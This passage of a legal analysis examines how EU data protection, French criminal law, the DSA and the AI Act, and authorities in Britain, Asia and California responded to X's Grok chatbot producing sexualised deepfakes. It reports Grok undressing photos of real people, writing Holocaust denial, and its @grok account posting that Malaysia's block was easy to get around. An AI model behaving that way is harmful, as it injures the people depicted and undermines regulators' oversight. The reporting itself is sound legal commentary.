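Article 35 of the GDPR overlaps closely with the DSA's ad hoc assessment, because both concern whether X studied the dangers before launch. The GDPR is narrower in that it covers people's data but not a platform's effect on public debate. But it has no threshold of 45 million users, and an ordinary bikini picture of an identifiable woman involves her personal data even if it falls outside the AI Act's ban.

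The Data Protection Commission leads for the whole EU because X's European headquarters are in Dublin, and it can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue (JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images*). Before deciding, it must send a draft decision to the other data protection authorities concerned, and a European board settles any serious disagreement. This protects against an overly lenient Irish decision but slows the procedure.

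Informal pressure from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has worked faster. In November 2026 the DPC objected that X was training AI on information about other people collected through Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO report relayed by EconoTimes in *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages gathered through AI agents and similar tools. These commitments change how companies build models, which the DSA regulates only indirectly, but they would not by themselves stop a chatbot from editing a photo to undress someone.

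### The French criminal investigation

Prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal investigation into X in July 2025, after complaints that the company had manipulated its algorithm. In November they extended it to Holocaust denial, because Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. In early January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes to the investigation.

On 3 February, investigators searched X's offices in Paris with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. A few weeks into the scandal, X was thus facing a French raid alongside the Irish inquiry, the DSA case and a British data protection investigation, as European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) noted. The suspected offences by then included:

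- complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children
- violating people's rights to their image through sexual deepfakes
- denying crimes against humanity
- fraudulently extracting data from a computer system and interfering with how it works
- running an illegal online platform as an organised group

Prosecutors also invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X has called the investigation politically motivated, and in 2025 it refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm.

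A criminal case can target individual managers, whereas the DSA and the AI Act mainly lead to fines and orders against companies. It is also harder to prove, because complicity generally requires that someone knowingly helped to commit a crime. The millions of pictures that Grok produced would not be enough on their own. Prosecutors would need to show what particular people knew and what they decided to do about it. The charge of Holocaust denial also raises the problem of attributing a chatbot's statement to a person.

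### Why these cases continue alongside the DSA and the AI Act

The DSA and the AI Act both expressly leave the GDPR in place. Under the GDPR, the Data Protection Commission protects the woman because X used her data, even if she has never opened an X account, while the DSA team looks at how the service affects society.

Authorities whose jurisdictions overlap must consult each other. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed Germany's competition authority to consider whether Facebook had broken the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and not to contradict their decisions. By similar reasoning, the Commission should consult the Irish data protection authority if its DSA decision depends on whether X used someone's photograph lawfully.

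Criminal law continues to apply because the DSA does not define crimes. It takes its definition of illegal content from other EU laws and from national law. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also does not prevent prosecution, and its preamble preserves national remedies that protect people's image, privacy and dignity. The woman can therefore go to the police and sue, whatever the European Commission does.

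X is an Irish company, but it cannot easily argue that only Ireland may investigate it. The EU's E-Commerce Directive generally requires a country to go through a company's home state before restricting its online service, but exempts steps in a criminal investigation.

The DSA still limits what a French court could do. Its hosting exemption covers criminal as well as civil liability, so prosecutors, like civil courts, must consider who provided the post.

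### How the two laws reach companies outside the EU

The DSA applies to intermediary services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The service must have a "substantial connection" with the EU, such as an office or a significant number of users there, or activities aimed at one or more member states. Prices in euros or local advertising would count as evidence of this connection, but being able to open a website from Paris is not enough by itself.

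An intermediary with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative in a member state. Authorities can address their decisions to this representative and hold it liable for breaches of the DSA. That member state then supervises the intermediary. If the intermediary appoints nobody, every member state may supervise it.

The AI Act applies to any foreign company that places an AI system or model on the EU market. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own product and offers that product in the EU. xAI therefore cannot avoid the Act's duties for models by supplying only the finished chatbot. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers whose AI output people use in the EU.

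A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation, answers the AI Office, and must resign if the provider breaks its duties. But the AI Act does not make the representative liable for the model in the way the DSA does for legal representatives. A foreign company that provides an ordinary chatbot, but not the model inside it, does not need a representative under the AI Act.

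It is less certain how these rules apply when the person typing the prompt is outside Europe. Suppose a man in Texas asks @grok to undress the woman from Lyon. The DSA would require X to consider that risk as long as Europeans can see the result, regardless of who typed the request. If X hid the picture from European users, the DSA would have less authority over it, although the woman could still suffer if her American colleagues saw it.

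The AI Act's ban would be harder to apply to the Texan's picture. xAI might run a European version of Grok that refused the request and an American version that accepted it, then argue that only the first was on the EU market. It is unsettled whether merely seeing a picture on X in the EU counts as "using" it there, and the Act's preamble refers to output that is *intended* for use in the EU. French criminal law may reach furthest, because it treats an online offence against someone living in France as committed in France.

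### When the platform is Irish and the model's developer is American

X has an Irish company that regulators can question, inspect and fine, while xAI has less of a presence in Europe. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises xAI wherever it is based, but xAI's smaller presence affects what the AI Office can do in practice.

Its officials may enter only premises in the EU. If they were investigating X as a deployer, they could search its Dublin office. They could not search xAI's offices in California or the American data centres that run Grok, and would have to rely on written requests, interviews and remote access to the chatbot. xAI risks fines if it refuses, but American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments. If xAI had few assets in Europe, an order to take the chatbot off the EU market would probably put more pressure on it than a fine.

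Regulators can also reach xAI, the American developer, through X. The Commission could require X to keep Grok off its network until the safeguards worked, and X has European staff, users and advertisers to lose. The Amsterdam court has already targeted both the developer and the platform, with separate orders against xAI and X. Even if the main fault lies in xAI's product, platform law is useful because regulators can reach the platform more easily.

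By contrast, any member state could enforce the DSA's ordinary duties against Grok's separate app if the app counts as an intermediary service in its own right and xAI has no establishment or legal representative in the EU. Similarly, the GDPR gives a company a single lead regulator only if it has an establishment in the EU. An American developer that stays out of the EU to avoid the Irish regulator could therefore face regulators in every member state.

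This could help victims if a regulator in their own country is willing to act. It could also lead to inconsistent decisions across the 27 member states, and even a simple order may be hard to deliver if the provider has no address in Europe. The AI Office's exclusive competence avoids the inconsistency, but orders may still be hard to deliver.

### How authorities outside the EU responded

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, took the approach closest to the DSA. On 12 January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. It asked, among other things, whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service and had removed such content quickly once it knew about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

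In early February Ofcom said that the investigation could take months, and that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The British government announced that month that it would close this gap. The EU had much the same problem that winter, since the DSA clearly applied to X but it was doubtful whether it covered the standalone Grok app.

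The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was able to go further than Ofcom. On 3 February it opened investigations into both X's Irish company and xAI. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry two weeks later, but named only X's company.

Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, both without waiting for an investigation. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to X and xAI but found that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. People in Malaysia could still reach the chatbot through X, where the @grok account posted that the restriction was easy to get around.

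Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February, after the companies had promised or introduced further safeguards. Blocking is a crude measure because it also prevents harmless uses of Grok, such as translating a letter. But the two governments stopped at least some of the supply within about two weeks of the surge, before the Commission opened its case.

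California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI, Grok's developer, on 14 January and two days later demanded that the company immediately stop creating and distributing the illegal images. This matters for the transatlantic argument because it shows that Grok's pictures drew objections and a legal demand in the United States as well as in Europe.

| Authority | Company or service targeted | Layer it acted on |
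|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X | Platform |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | X and xAI | Use of personal data in the platform and the AI system |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok | Access to the AI system |
| California's attorney general | xAI | AI system and the images it made |

None of these measures required xAI to retrain or withdraw the underlying model. The authorities wanted to stop specific images, which a company can do by changing the chatbot or the platform around it.

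### The objections from X and the US government

Three cases challenging X's €120 million DSA fine reached the EU's General Court in February 2026, one from Musk, one from X.AI Holdings, and a joint one from X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). The challenge does not concern Grok, but its outcome could determine which companies the Commission can hold responsible under the DSA in any later decision about the chatbot.

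According to the case summary in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings disputes that it provides X and objects to the Commission's use of the "single economic entity" doctrine from EU competition law. The company argues that the DSA contains no mandate for using this doctrine and that the Commission never showed that Musk and the companies formed one unit. It also complains that the Commission withheld evidence, ignored how new the alleged breaches were, and fined it for a period before it existed.

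The last complaint seems reasonable to bring to court, since a company cannot have broken a duty before it was incorporated, although a successor can sometimes inherit liability. The doctrine itself is harder to judge. It prevents a group from placing its European platform in a company with little money and keeping the profits elsewhere, but it also lets the Commission impose liability on companies that the DSA never expressly mentions.

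X also presents the case as a matter of free speech. Its affiliate argues that the Commission interpreted the rule on deceptive design in a way that conflicts with the DSA's own aim of promoting free speech. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), a statement by a legal advocacy group that supports X's challenge, calls the DSA "an online censorship law". That label poorly describes this decision, which was about checkmarks, advertisements and data for researchers. The complaint would be stronger if the Commission used the DSA's open-ended risk duties against lawful political answers from Grok.

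On 24 September the US government applied to intervene in the cases brought by Musk and by the two X companies. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) makes three related objections. The first is that the Commission tried to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The second is that the Commission's approach to who counts as the "provider" may exceed the accepted limits of jurisdiction. The third concerns the "corporate veil", the principle that authorities generally cannot look behind a company to pursue its shareholders.

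The US Department of Justice particularly objects that the Commission included both Musk, as a private individual, and American businesses with "no connections to the digital services at issue". As the department quotes it, the decision bases the fine on the turnover of the "single economic unit" that Musk ultimately controls, or on that of X Holdings. The department wants any judgment to be consistent with how territorial jurisdiction is generally understood in international law, and it fears the consequences for other American technology companies.

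The territorial objection is weak against X's Irish company because it has its seat in Dublin and supplies a service to Europeans. The objection is stronger for the parent companies and strongest for Musk's other businesses, at least as they stood when the Commission adopted the decision. In a future decision about Grok, the Commission could point out that SpaceX now belongs to X's group, but it would still have to persuade the court that the DSA allows it to combine the companies.

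Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that it enforces them objectively and transparently (Cook and Chan). He added that the judges who would decide the case were "fully independent" (BNN Bloomberg, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026). This is a good answer to the suggestion that Europe may not regulate American services at all, but an appeal to sovereignty cannot settle the narrower objection about shareholders.

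American officials had objected on broader political grounds well before the application. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on all American technology platforms and on the American people. Later that month, the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four campaigners. One of the campaigners was Imran Ahmed, whose organisation later published the estimate of 3 million sexualised Grok images.

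The EU and the United States are closer on intimate images, however, than this suggests. Since May 2026, the US federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, expressly including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown did not consent to their publication. The Act applies after publication, while the DSA and the AI Act also require safeguards beforehand. Because both sides restrict such images, a Commission decision limited to Grok's nude images would be hard to portray as an attack on speech that the United States protects. Washington could still object if the Commission made Musk or SpaceX pay the fine.
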